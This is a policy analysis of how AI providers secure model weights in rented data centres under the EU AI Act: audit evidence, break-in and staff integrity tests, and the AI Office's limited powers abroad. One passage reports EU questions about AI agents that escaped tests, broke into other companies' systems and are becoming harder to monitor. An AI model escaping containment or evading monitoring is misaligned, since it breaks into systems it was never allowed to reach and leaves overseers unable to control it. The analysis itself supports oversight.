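Confidential computing remains suitable against the first two adversaries, so these attacks don't give a provider grounds to call it inappropriate under Appendix 4.2 and leave it out. Because of the attacks, though, a provider can't rely on it alone if the Security Goal covers technicians acting on orders. For Heron, the provider would also need to control access to the servers, for instance with its own cage and guards, or keep its strongest model out of that hall.

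## Checking a data centre that the provider does not run

Cages, guards and entry rules protect the weights only if people follow the procedures, and the provider's own staff are seldom at a rented site to check. Appendix 4.5 of the Code still requires signatories to obtain assurance that their measures meet the Security Goal, in addition to the site inspections in Appendix 4.2.

### Which checks a tenant can carry out

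Three measures in Appendix 4.5 apply directly to a building: independent security reviews, red-teaming of physical access, and "periodic personnel integrity testing". In red-teaming, testers attack a site with permission. The Code doesn't define integrity testing, but the term usually means staging a temptation or trick to see whether employees follow the rules.

The European Commission's text does not specify how often inspections must happen or who must do them, so patrols by the operator's guards can count if the provider has proof of them. The text requires reviews and red-teaming only "as appropriate", but it does not qualify inspections and integrity testing in this way, so a provider that can't arrange them needs an alternative.

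The Code also calls for independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". Even a provider with a large security team shouldn't rely on this exemption for a data centre its experts cannot enter, because they cannot judge guards they have never seen at work.

The operator largely decides which of these checks a provider can make. AWS does not let customers tour its data centres, because visitors would come near other customers' machines, and it keeps the addresses confidential. A provider renting from AWS can test its own accounts and employees but cannot inspect the hall or send testers to try to get in. A hall built for one provider has no other customers to protect, so the provider can inspect it and stage break-ins if the operator and the landlord agree. At any site, integrity tests on technicians need their employer's cooperation.

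### Certificates, audit reports and questionnaires

The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The questionnaire is the hardest to rank because it can cover the provider's own concerns, which an audit report may not, but nobody checks the answers.

| Evidence | Who examines what | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | An accredited body examines how the operator manages security | Usually every year, with renewal every three years | Whether the guards at one hall do their job |
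| SOC 2 report | An audit firm examines the operator's own list of controls | Once or twice a year | Suppliers and sites outside the report |
| Questionnaire | The operator describes itself | When a customer asks | False or outdated answers |
| Pooled audit | Several customers' auditors examine the operator | Yearly in the best-known case | Sites that the group did not choose |
| Provider's own inspection | The provider's staff examine the hall and the machines | As often as the contract allows | Whatever happens between visits |
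| Agreed break-in test | Hired testers try to reach the machines | Perhaps once a year | Thefts that the operator's management would help with |

**Certificates.** ISO 27001 is the best-known standard for managing information security. The State of AI explains that the certificate comes from a certification body that a national accreditation body has assessed. CoreWeave displays badges for this standard and several others, and offers detailed documents on request. A badge does not show what the certificate covers. For example, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its ISO 27001 certificate covers its API (the interface through which developers use its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. That description does not mention clusters that train unreleased models, so a provider offering such a certificate as evidence about a training site would first have to show that it covers the site.

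In a **SOC 2 report**, an audit firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, so it is much better evidence about guards and doors. According to AWS's *SOC* page, Ernst & Young audits AWS, and each SOC 2 report covers 12 months ending in March or September. The reports include the physical security of AWS's data centres.

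For a SOC 2 report, an auditor checks the operator against controls that the operator itself has described, which may not match the provider's Security Goal. For example, if the operator requires visitors to sign a log, the auditor can confirm that they signed, but this does not test whether an executive could have the log altered.

Customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to read AWS's SOC 2 report. They may share it only if the report's terms allow it, so a provider should check those terms before attaching the report to its Model Report. AWS also publishes a summary, SOC 3, which anyone can read, but it leaves out the internal detail a provider would most want to check.

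**Questionnaires.** AWS offers ready-made answers to several standard questionnaires, including one from the Cloud Security Alliance. These save work, but a standard form is unlikely to cover a technician acting on orders. Heron's provider would need to add its own questions, such as whether anyone on the night shift has both a cabinet key and an administrator's login, who can change the entry records, and where the last ten failed drives went. The last question is the most useful because the operator has to look up ten real drives and can't just quote its policy.

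### What a SOC 2 report can leave out

Under the carve-out method, a company that rents computers from a data centre operator can exclude the operator's controls from its own SOC 2 report. The company must still describe the services it buys and the types of control it expects the operator to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the inclusive method, the audit also covers the operator's controls.

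METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a public example of how an organisation checks a data centre it does not run, although METR is not a model provider. METR runs its evaluation platform on AWS. Its auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR had designed its controls suitably as of 1 August 2025, provided that AWS applied the controls METR assumed. The report lists two such controls, neither of which the auditor evaluated: AWS guards the data centres and destroys old hardware. METR itself reviews AWS's SOC 2 report at least once a year.

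This is not improper, and the report discloses it. But a reader who saw only "SOC 2" on METR's website might think that an auditor had checked the building. A model provider's report could mislead readers in the same way, and the building in that case may hold the model's weights.

A provider can trace the assumption downwards as follows:

1. Find the suppliers that the first report leaves out, and the controls it assumes they have.
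2. Obtain each supplier's report, and check that it covers those controls, the right site and the right dates.
3. Look for a further carve-out, such as a landlord who employs the guards, and obtain that company's report too.
4. Stop at a report that covers the actual building, or record the point where the evidence runs out.

For METR, the second report is AWS's. AWS does not disclose the addresses of its data centres, so a customer can probably trace the machines it rents to a region but not to a particular hall.

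**The provider's report and the data centre's report may also cover different periods.** The cloud company Flexential has a public SOC 3 report for November 2022 to October 2023, which names Equinix as the company that houses its equipment in Europe. A SOC 2 report from Equinix, also available online, covers November 2021 to October 2022, ending the day before Flexential's period begins. A customer who only checked that both companies had a report would have missed this problem, so a careful customer would have compared the dates and asked for Equinix's next report.

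Model providers' public documents give less detail. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, but only people with an account on its portal can read it, so the public cannot tell whether it excludes the data centre operators' controls. In its *Security Measures*, OpenAI promises locked doors, guards and video surveillance at "OpenAI facilities", which does not clearly include data centres run by other companies. An older version of Anthropic's list of the companies that process customers' data, copied by ConductAtlas, names Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure and gives the location of each as "Worldwide".

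CoreWeave, which names Mistral among its customers, says it requires the landlords of its data centres to adhere to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It does not name the landlords there. "Adhere" is vague, because SOC 2 is a kind of audit report and a landlord could claim to follow its criteria without ever being audited. Large landlords do commission these audits. Digital Realty, for example, had an auditor examine its data-centre services for the whole of 2023. Mistral should ask CoreWeave for the equivalent report on each building that holds Mistral's model weights.

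### How European banks audit cloud operators together

Banks faced the same problem earlier. They had to be able to audit their cloud operators, and an operator with thousands of customers did not want thousands of audits. In 2017 a group of financial firms began auditing jointly as the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG).

*Collaborative Cloud Audit Group* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) sets out the joint audit method for Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company. It assumes that a separate audit takes 100 units of work, 80 of which are the same for every customer. Two separate audits would take the operator 200 units, and a joint one 120. On the same assumptions, a joint audit for five model providers would take the operator 180 units instead of 500.

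Each member of the audit group must already have an unrestricted right to audit the operator. The members use their own internal auditors rather than hiring one firm for the whole group. The operator waives its confidentiality agreements so that the members can share evidence, and each member then draws its own conclusions. The operator can correct factual errors before the group finishes its report. The audit concentrates on the buildings, the hardware, the host software and the operator's staff, which customers cannot see for themselves.

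The banks' 2018 plan for auditing Microsoft included on-site inspections of data centres. Urbas (2021), who works at Google Cloud, reported that the group, by then 39 institutions, audited Google entirely remotely in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023, auditors worked both remotely and on site for the group's fifth annual audit of AWS, according to AWS News Feed's *AWS completes CCAG 2023 community audit for financial services customers in Europe* (2024).

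The 2024 audit ran from February to December. The banks' auditors did all their fieldwork on site, at two AWS locations in Europe and North America, and looked at access controls, administrators with special powers, suppliers and the handling of staff. AWS does not say whether either location was a data centre, and the public accounts do not establish that anyone walked through a data hall. These accounts come from the operators, who describe the audits as successes but do not publish the findings.

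Other groups have also adopted joint audits. German insurers completed a second joint audit of AWS in March 2026, and the Journal of Cyber Policy's *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit* describes a similar scheme for London banks.

A model provider with a dedicated cluster has more reason to visit the data centre than a bank whose records move between buildings, because the provider knows where its weights are and has to worry about someone opening the servers. Some in the financial sector doubt that visits are worth the trouble. *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, submitted to the European Banking Authority, argued that physical access matters less as data spreads over more sites and countries, which is reasonable for such a bank.

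No model provider is confirmed to have joined or announced a pooled audit of a data centre operator. The method banks use would need changes. Bank supervisors expect banks to have audit rights, which gives banks leverage that model providers lack. Model providers are also close rivals, and if each sent its own auditors, OpenAI's staff could learn about weaknesses in a hall that also holds Anthropic's weights. An independent firm could do the audit and give each provider only the findings that affect it. In a hall built for a single provider, there is little to audit jointly beyond the operator's general rules and staff vetting.

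### Visits and break-in tests

The provider's own staff can check the operator's claims by inspecting the data hall. CoreWeave, for example, advertises fences, guards, biometric entry, locked cabinets and a camera at every access point. An inspector can ask for footage from a particular night, try the badge of someone who has left, and test whether the cabinets are locked. CoreWeave's public description mentions shredding paper on site but not what happens to failed drives, so the inspector should also ask to see the failed drives.

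Small devices are much harder to find than an open door. If one of a hall's 1,000 servers contains an interposer, inspectors who open 50 servers at random have a 5% chance of finding it. If they repeat this every month and the device stays in place, the chance over a year is about 46%. Starting with any servers that shut down without an approved repair improves the odds.

An operator with two weeks' warning of a visit can fill gaps in the guards' rota and lock every cabinet. An unannounced visit gives a truer picture, but some operators require at least a few hours' notice so they can find an escort.

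**An agreed break-in test** shows whether the defences stop someone trying to get past them. The operator and the landlord must both consent in writing, or the testers may be committing burglary. If the site has armed guards, someone in charge of them also needs to know about the test, for the testers' safety. CoreWeave hires outside companies to test its "products and services", but that phrase does not clearly cover its buildings, so a tenant should ask whether they are tested too.

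For Heron, the testers' goal might be to reach the provider's cabinets and leave a harmless box marked with a phone number. The provider then learns whether they got in and how many days pass before someone finds the box and calls. If nobody calls for three weeks, the site's regular inspections are not working, even if they are logged as completed.

The same exercise can include an integrity test, which the operator should run. For example, a caller could claim to work for the provider and ask a technician to carry a drive to the loading dock. A result with no failures should be read with caution, because if one technician in four would comply, all ten randomly chosen technicians would still refuse about 6% of the time. Many sites have too few technicians for a firm conclusion, but even one technician complying is informative.

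An agreed test, however well planned, does not show what would happen if the operator's management ordered a theft, because someone in that management has approved the test.

### A data hall that opens after the audit

Suppose the operator of Heron's Texas cluster has a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to December 2026. On 1 February 2027, the operator opens a new hall and offers the provider space there. If the auditor takes nine to ten weeks after the period ends to issue the report, as AWS describes, it appears in early March. In April the provider has a recent report, but it does not cover the new hall because the hall opened after the audit period ended.

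| Claim about the new hall in April | Can the provider make it? |
|---|---|
| The operator's controls worked in its other halls in 2026 | Yes, as the auditor's opinion, along with any exceptions the auditor found |
| The operator uses the same controls in the new hall | Only as the operator's own statement |
| The servers run approved software | Yes, if they pass attestation, subject to the physical attacks described earlier |
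| An auditor has tested the new hall | No |
| Nobody has tampered with the machines since February | No |

The operator may reply that the report already covers the hall's region. AWS adds new regions to its reports at the next review cycle, but does not explain how it treats a new hall in an existing region. Either way, an auditor cannot have tested the guards at a hall that opened after the audit. The new hall may also differ from the others in ways that matter, such as having a different landlord, newly hired technicians or builders still working next door.

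Several documents could fill the gap, but most of them take months.

| Evidence | Earliest date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own inspection | April 2027 | The state of the hall on that day |
| Operator's bridge letter | April 2027 | The operator's word for the time since the last report |
| Type 1 report on the new hall | Mid-August 2027 | The design of the controls on one date |
| Next Type 2 report, if the operator has one every six months | Early September 2027 | Up to five months of operation |
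| Next Type 2 report, if it has one a year | Early March 2028 | Up to 11 months of operation |

A bridge letter covers the time after an audit period. AWS issues one every month, called a "Continued Operations Letter". Because a bridge letter is the company's own statement, it adds little to a questionnaire about the new hall. The August date assumes that the operator orders a Type 1 report as of 1 April and that the report takes as long as METR's, which the auditor signed four and a half months after the date it covered.

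Auditors often test a sample of sites, so even the next report could include the new hall in its scope without anyone having visited it. The provider should ask the operator to have the auditor include the hall by name in the sample.

The inspection is therefore the only independent evidence available in April. Ideally, the provider's staff would go twice. On the first visit, before the servers arrive, they would look for devices hidden during construction, when many contractors could move freely through the building. On the second, just before the weights arrive, they would compare the machines' serial numbers with the delivery list and check the door records since February.

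The provider could then write in its Model Report that an auditor tested the operator's other halls in 2026, that the operator says it applies the same controls in the new hall, and that the provider's own staff inspected it in April. If the operator refuses the inspection, the provider has only the operator's word that the hall is physically secure, and should keep Heron elsewhere until an auditor has visited.

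## Showing compliance to the AI Office, and its limits abroad

A signatory reports its findings about a site to the AI Office in the Model Report, which it delivers by the time it puts the model on the EU market. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. The Office has no staff in the data halls, so it relies heavily on this report for information about a rented site.

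### What a signatory reports about security

Measure 7.3 of the Code lists the contents of the report. On security, the signatory has to describe:

- its Security Goal
- all the security measures it has put in place, and how they meet the Goal
- how far they match international standards or guidance, such as RAND's report on protecting weights
- why any alternative to a measure in Appendix 4 achieves the same objective.

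The list does not mention sites or operators. A provider could describe its encryption and "the guards at our data centres" without revealing that other companies employ the guards. The Office could not then judge whether the measures would stop an operator's technician. A recital in the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, ties the level of detail in reporting to the size of the risk. For Heron, this supports listing each site's operator, the measures the operator performs there and the date of the latest evidence.

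A report that lists site addresses and known security gaps would also help a thief. Signatories can deliver it through a secure channel, and the provider could use code names for the sites and separately send the Office a list of what they stand for.

Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from independent security reviews, within the confidentiality limits described earlier. A signatory must justify not using an outside evaluator to test its model, but the measure does not require it to explain why it attached no outside security review of a data hall.

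A provider in California might have to redact technical details under the national security exception in Measure 7.7 because US export controls prohibit sending them abroad. The AI Office would see the redactions and could ask about them. Article 91 of the Act, which covers formal requests, does not repeat the exception, so the Office could formally request information that US law forbids the provider to send.

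US controls have already slowed the EU's work. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again.

Secrecy laws that bind only the operator are harder to notice. Suppose the operator in Texas also guards a hall for a US defence agency and is legally barred from disclosing how. Heron's provider never receives those details, so it has nothing to redact and the report looks complete. A careful provider would state in the report that it asked for the details and got no answer.

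### The powers in force since August 2026

The Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor. If a dialogue does not settle the matter, the Office can use the formal powers that took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Office can do | Possible use at a rented site |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the provider | Ask for the register, the contract terms and inspection results |
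| 92 | Evaluate the model through interfaces, source code and other technical means | Log in to the servers that host the model |
| 93 | Request risk mitigation, or that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Make continued sale depend on better protection |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Punish weak security or a false answer |

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaching the Act, ignoring an information request, answering one wrongly or incompletely, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a requested measure. Article 99(5) sets a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million, but it concerns AI systems, as Mondaq correctly explains. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) mistakenly applies that lower cap to failures over information and access under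 Article 101. If Heron's provider had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine for misleading the Office about a data hall would be €60 million, the same as for leaving the hall unguarded.

The Commission can impose these fines only for intentional or negligent conduct. This softens the strict reading of Article 55 as an obligation of result, because the Commission could not fine a provider for an operator's hidden lapse if the provider had checked as often as a careful company would.

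Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the AI Office may be unable to enforce the rules for an older model at a badly guarded site until then.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and "the infrastructure used for hosting" it. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The provider must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation.

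A lease that bars outsiders from the operator's machines could be such a constraint, so a provider should negotiate an exception before it signs. On a platform like Amazon Bedrock, the provider has no access of its own to share with the Office. It would have to offer a copy of the model hosted elsewhere. The Office could use that copy to test how the model behaves, but not to check how well AWS protects the copies on Bedrock.

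The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the evaluators' access. This conflicts with the alarms that protect the weights, because unlogged access is hard to tell from theft. The provider can set up a separate copy of the model for the evaluators and leave the alarms on everywhere else. At a rented site, the operator may keep logs that the provider cannot switch off. If the Commission takes away a copy of the weights, the provider should add that copy to the register too.

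**Corrective measures.** As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. To request better security, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model without meeting that condition, although any request must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without using Article 93.

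In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each information request restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. A provider might therefore need the door records from a data hall in Texas long after the lease has ended. The contract should oblige the operator to hand over these records before deleting them.

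### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 within a month to request information from AI companies. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The most likely date is 24 August, which Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler works for a firm that represents providers before the Office. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

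According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request, but if it does, it must not mislead the Office. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply, so a provider should not treat the title as permission not to answer.

One set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. The other went to selected developers of the most advanced models. In it, the Commission asked whether they had suitable cybersecurity and physical safeguards, and how they would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. Physical protection was therefore among the first things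 the Commission asked about. It is unconfirmed whether the questions distinguished rented buildings from owned ones.

In August, the Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. In October, the news agency AWP identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the requests as an investigation, but the Commission can send such requests without opening formal proceedings.

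Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had answered and that the Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine or finding of a breach has been confirmed.

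Explaining the second round, Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Those incidents began in the companies' own tests. After a break-in at a rented hall, the provider might know even less, because the first people to notice would work for the operator or the landlord.

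**Models still in training.** The incidents also started a dispute about when the Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, maintain that the rules do not cover that phase.

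If someone stole an unfinished model from a training cluster in Texas, the provider could argue that the Act did not yet cover the model. The Commission could reply that a stolen model can harm the EU as much as an escaped one, particularly if the thief uses it against a European hospital or bank. No court has ruled on this. A signatory has a weaker argument because Commitment 6 expressly covers development.

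The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people, but The New Indian Express gave a total of about 125 in October. The figures conflict, perhaps because they count different groups.

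The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. If the systemic-risk rules cover 15 providers, 40 people are fewer than three per provider, and they also have to test models and follow up incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

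### Whether officials may enter the building

A larger staff would not solve the problem, because the Act does not let the Office enter a data centre to check how a provider protects a model. Article 92 provides for access to the model by "technical means and tools", and the implementing regulation's phrase about hosting infrastructure most naturally means a login. The regulation does not mention entering premises, and it could not add that power to the Act anyway, because an implementing regulation can only fill in the Act's details.

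The 2026 amendments introduced inspections for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, but the security duty covers only the model within a system. Under the amended Article 75, the Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 75a allows officials supervising these systems to enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

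This power does not extend to most rented halls, because the premises must be "located in the Union" and belong to the "operator" concerned. In the Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and similar companies, but not a company that merely runs a data centre. Officials could probably enter the Dublin office of a company that sells a chatbot. They might also enter a cage that the company leases in an Irish data hall, but the rest of the hall belongs to someone else.

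This kind of inspection must concern the rules on AI systems, so the Office may not use one as a pretext for checking how a provider guards its weights. If officials happened to find an unguarded server, they could arguably use the evidence in a case about the model, because the article allows them to use the information for the purposes of the whole Act.

Other EU laws go further.

| Law | Whose premises officials may inspect | Premises outside the EU |
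|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | Nobody's | No power |
| AI Act, certain AI systems (Article 75a) | Providers, deployers and similar companies | No power |
| Digital Services Act, Article 69 | The largest online platforms and search engines, and other businesses likely to have relevant information | Not mentioned |
| DORA, Articles 36 and 39 | Technology suppliers that are critical to financial firms | Only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object |
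| NIS2 | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | No power for national authorities to enter |

When the Commission investigates an online platform under the Digital Services Act, it can also inspect other businesses that may reasonably know about the suspected breach. A cloud company that hosts the platform could be one of them. The AI Act has no comparable provision for a company that hosts a model.

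DORA expressly allows inspections abroad, but only if the overseer needs the inspection to do its job, the site serves financial firms in the EU, the supplier agrees, and the authority of the country concerned has received notice and not objected.

These conditions reflect a basic rule of international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The EU may still regulate foreign companies that sell in its market, and the Act binds model providers wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can therefore write to a company in California about a data centre in Texas, but it cannot send officials to search it. The landlord's invitation might not be enough, because US authorities could object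 to foreign officials inspecting the site.

### Why the Office has to go through the provider

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 address the model's provider. If a Texas cloud company ignores an email from the Office about Heron, the Act sets no penalty, because the company has no duty to answer.

The one exception is an operator that also develops models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft must account for the security of their own models, and SpaceX was training Grok at a site where Anthropic agreed to rent capacity. The Office could ask the company behind Grok how it protects its model there, and so learn about the fences and guards that both companies rely on. It could not demand an account of Anthropic's machines from that company in the same way, because that duty falls on Anthropic.

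Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents and met its obligations. It keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, supplies information on request and cooperates with the AI Office. The Office can write to the representative as well as the provider, or instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why.

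A representative gives the Office an address in Europe and someone who may alert it to problems. It doesn't give the Office better access to the machines, because the representative is often a service firm that knows only what the provider tells it. DORA is stricter. It lets financial firms use a critical technology supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated as critical.

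**Leverage.** The Office's main strength is that it can make the provider obtain the evidence. A provider that wants to keep selling in the EU has to press its operator for door records, pay for an audit or move the model. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Member states' courts can enforce a fine against a provider's assets in the EU. Collecting it in the United States would be much harder, because American courts do not usually enforce foreign penalties. Even so, a company with many European customers has a lot to lose.

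The leverage depends on whether the Commission is willing to use it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The leverage also depends on whether the provider has anywhere else to run its model.

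### EU laws that bind operators directly

**NIS2** applies directly to cloud and data-centre companies, and contract terms are only a small part of it. These companies must manage risks to their networks and buildings and report significant incidents to national authorities, which can inspect and fine them. A cloud company that offers services in the EU but has no office there must appoint a representative.

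Whether this covers a foreign cluster used only for training depends on who runs it and for whom:

- An American operator that rents a Texas cluster to an American provider, and sells nothing in Europe, is outside NIS2.
- If a French provider rented the same cluster, the operator would arguably be offering a service in the EU, and NIS2 could apply to it.
- A large cloud company with European customers is already covered. A national authority might ask about policies that the company applies worldwide, but it would have difficulty justifying questions about a Texas hall that no European customer uses.

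Even where NIS2 applies, it protects the operator's services in general rather than one customer's model weights. The national authority also reports to its own government, not to the AI Office.

DORA's overseers supervise suppliers they have designated as critical. The first list, published in November 2025, includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The overseers focus on the services these suppliers provide to banks, insurers and other financial firms. They could ask AWS about the host software that banks and model providers both use, and improving it would benefit both. But a cluster that only trains models does not serve financial firms, so it would not meet DORA's conditions for an inspection abroad, even if AWS ran the cluster and agreed to the inspection.

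The Commission's cloud proposals of June 2026 will not bind operators until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them, and they may change before then. It is unconfirmed whether they would give operators security duties towards model providers or apply to sites outside the EU. A law that applied only to cloud services sold in Europe, as NIS2 does, would not cover a Texas cluster whose only customer is American.

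### A request about the Texas cluster

Suppose Heron's provider is based in California and has a representative in Dublin. On 7 June 2027, the AI Office gives the provider four weeks to show that nobody at its Texas cluster can steal Heron. The Office sends its questions to the provider and a copy to the representative.

The representative can supply the documents it already holds, but these describe the site as it was when the provider last updated them. The provider forwards most of the questions to the cloud company that runs the cluster. That company has ten days under its contract to help with official requests, and it has to ask its landlord about the doors.

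| The Office's question | Who knows | What the provider can send | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the saved versions of Heron? | Provider and cloud company | Its register, with the cloud company's dated list of drives | Duplicates that the cloud company did not report |
| Who entered the hall in May? | Landlord | Door records | Deleted entries, and people who followed a colleague in |
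| Are the technicians vetted? | Cloud company | A written statement, and perhaps an auditor's report | The checks on each person |
| Could a technician read the weights from a running server? | Provider | Software settings, plans of the cage and the result of a break-in test | Devices fitted since the last inspection |
| What happened to the failed drives? | Cloud company and its shredding firm | Serial numbers and destruction certificates | Whether the firm shredded those drives |

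The landlord might hand over the door records but refuse to release camera footage, because it shows other customers' staff. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. If the landlord still refuses, the provider should report the refusal, because concealing the missing footage would make its answer incomplete, and the Office can fine the provider for that.

Each answer should state its source. If the cloud company lied about vetting its technicians, therented data centre's customer could still truthfully write "The cloud company told us on 17 June that it vets every technician", but "Every technician has passed a background check" would be false. A provider that repeated the false claim after making reasonable checks could argue against a fine on the grounds that it was neither intentional nor negligent. The Office could not fine the cloud company for the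 lie, because the Act does not require that company to tell the truth about Heron. The provider could sue it under the contract, but only after discovering the lie.

The Office may decide that the answers are insufficient and evaluate the model under Article 92. Its experts could log in from Brussels and check which software the servers run, who has permission to open the weights and whether the outbound traffic limit works, but they could not check remotely whether the cage is locked.

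The most practical solution is an inspection by a private firm. A firm that the provider hires under its contract with the operator does not exercise the EU's public powers, so the rule against enforcement abroad does not prevent the inspection. During a dialogue under Article 93, the provider could offer to have an independent firm inspect the Texas hall twice a year without warning and send the results to the Office. The Commission can make such an offer binding if it addresses a systemic risk. The operator would still have no duty to the Commission, but the provider would be liable if the inspections stopped. The provider should therefore get written consent from the operator and the landlord before making the offer.

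If they refuse, the provider can move Heron to another site. If it does not move the model, the Commission can take Heron off the EU market, but the weights would still be in Texas, behind the same guards. The provider would also have less reason to answer the Office's next letter, because it would no longer be selling Heron in Europe.
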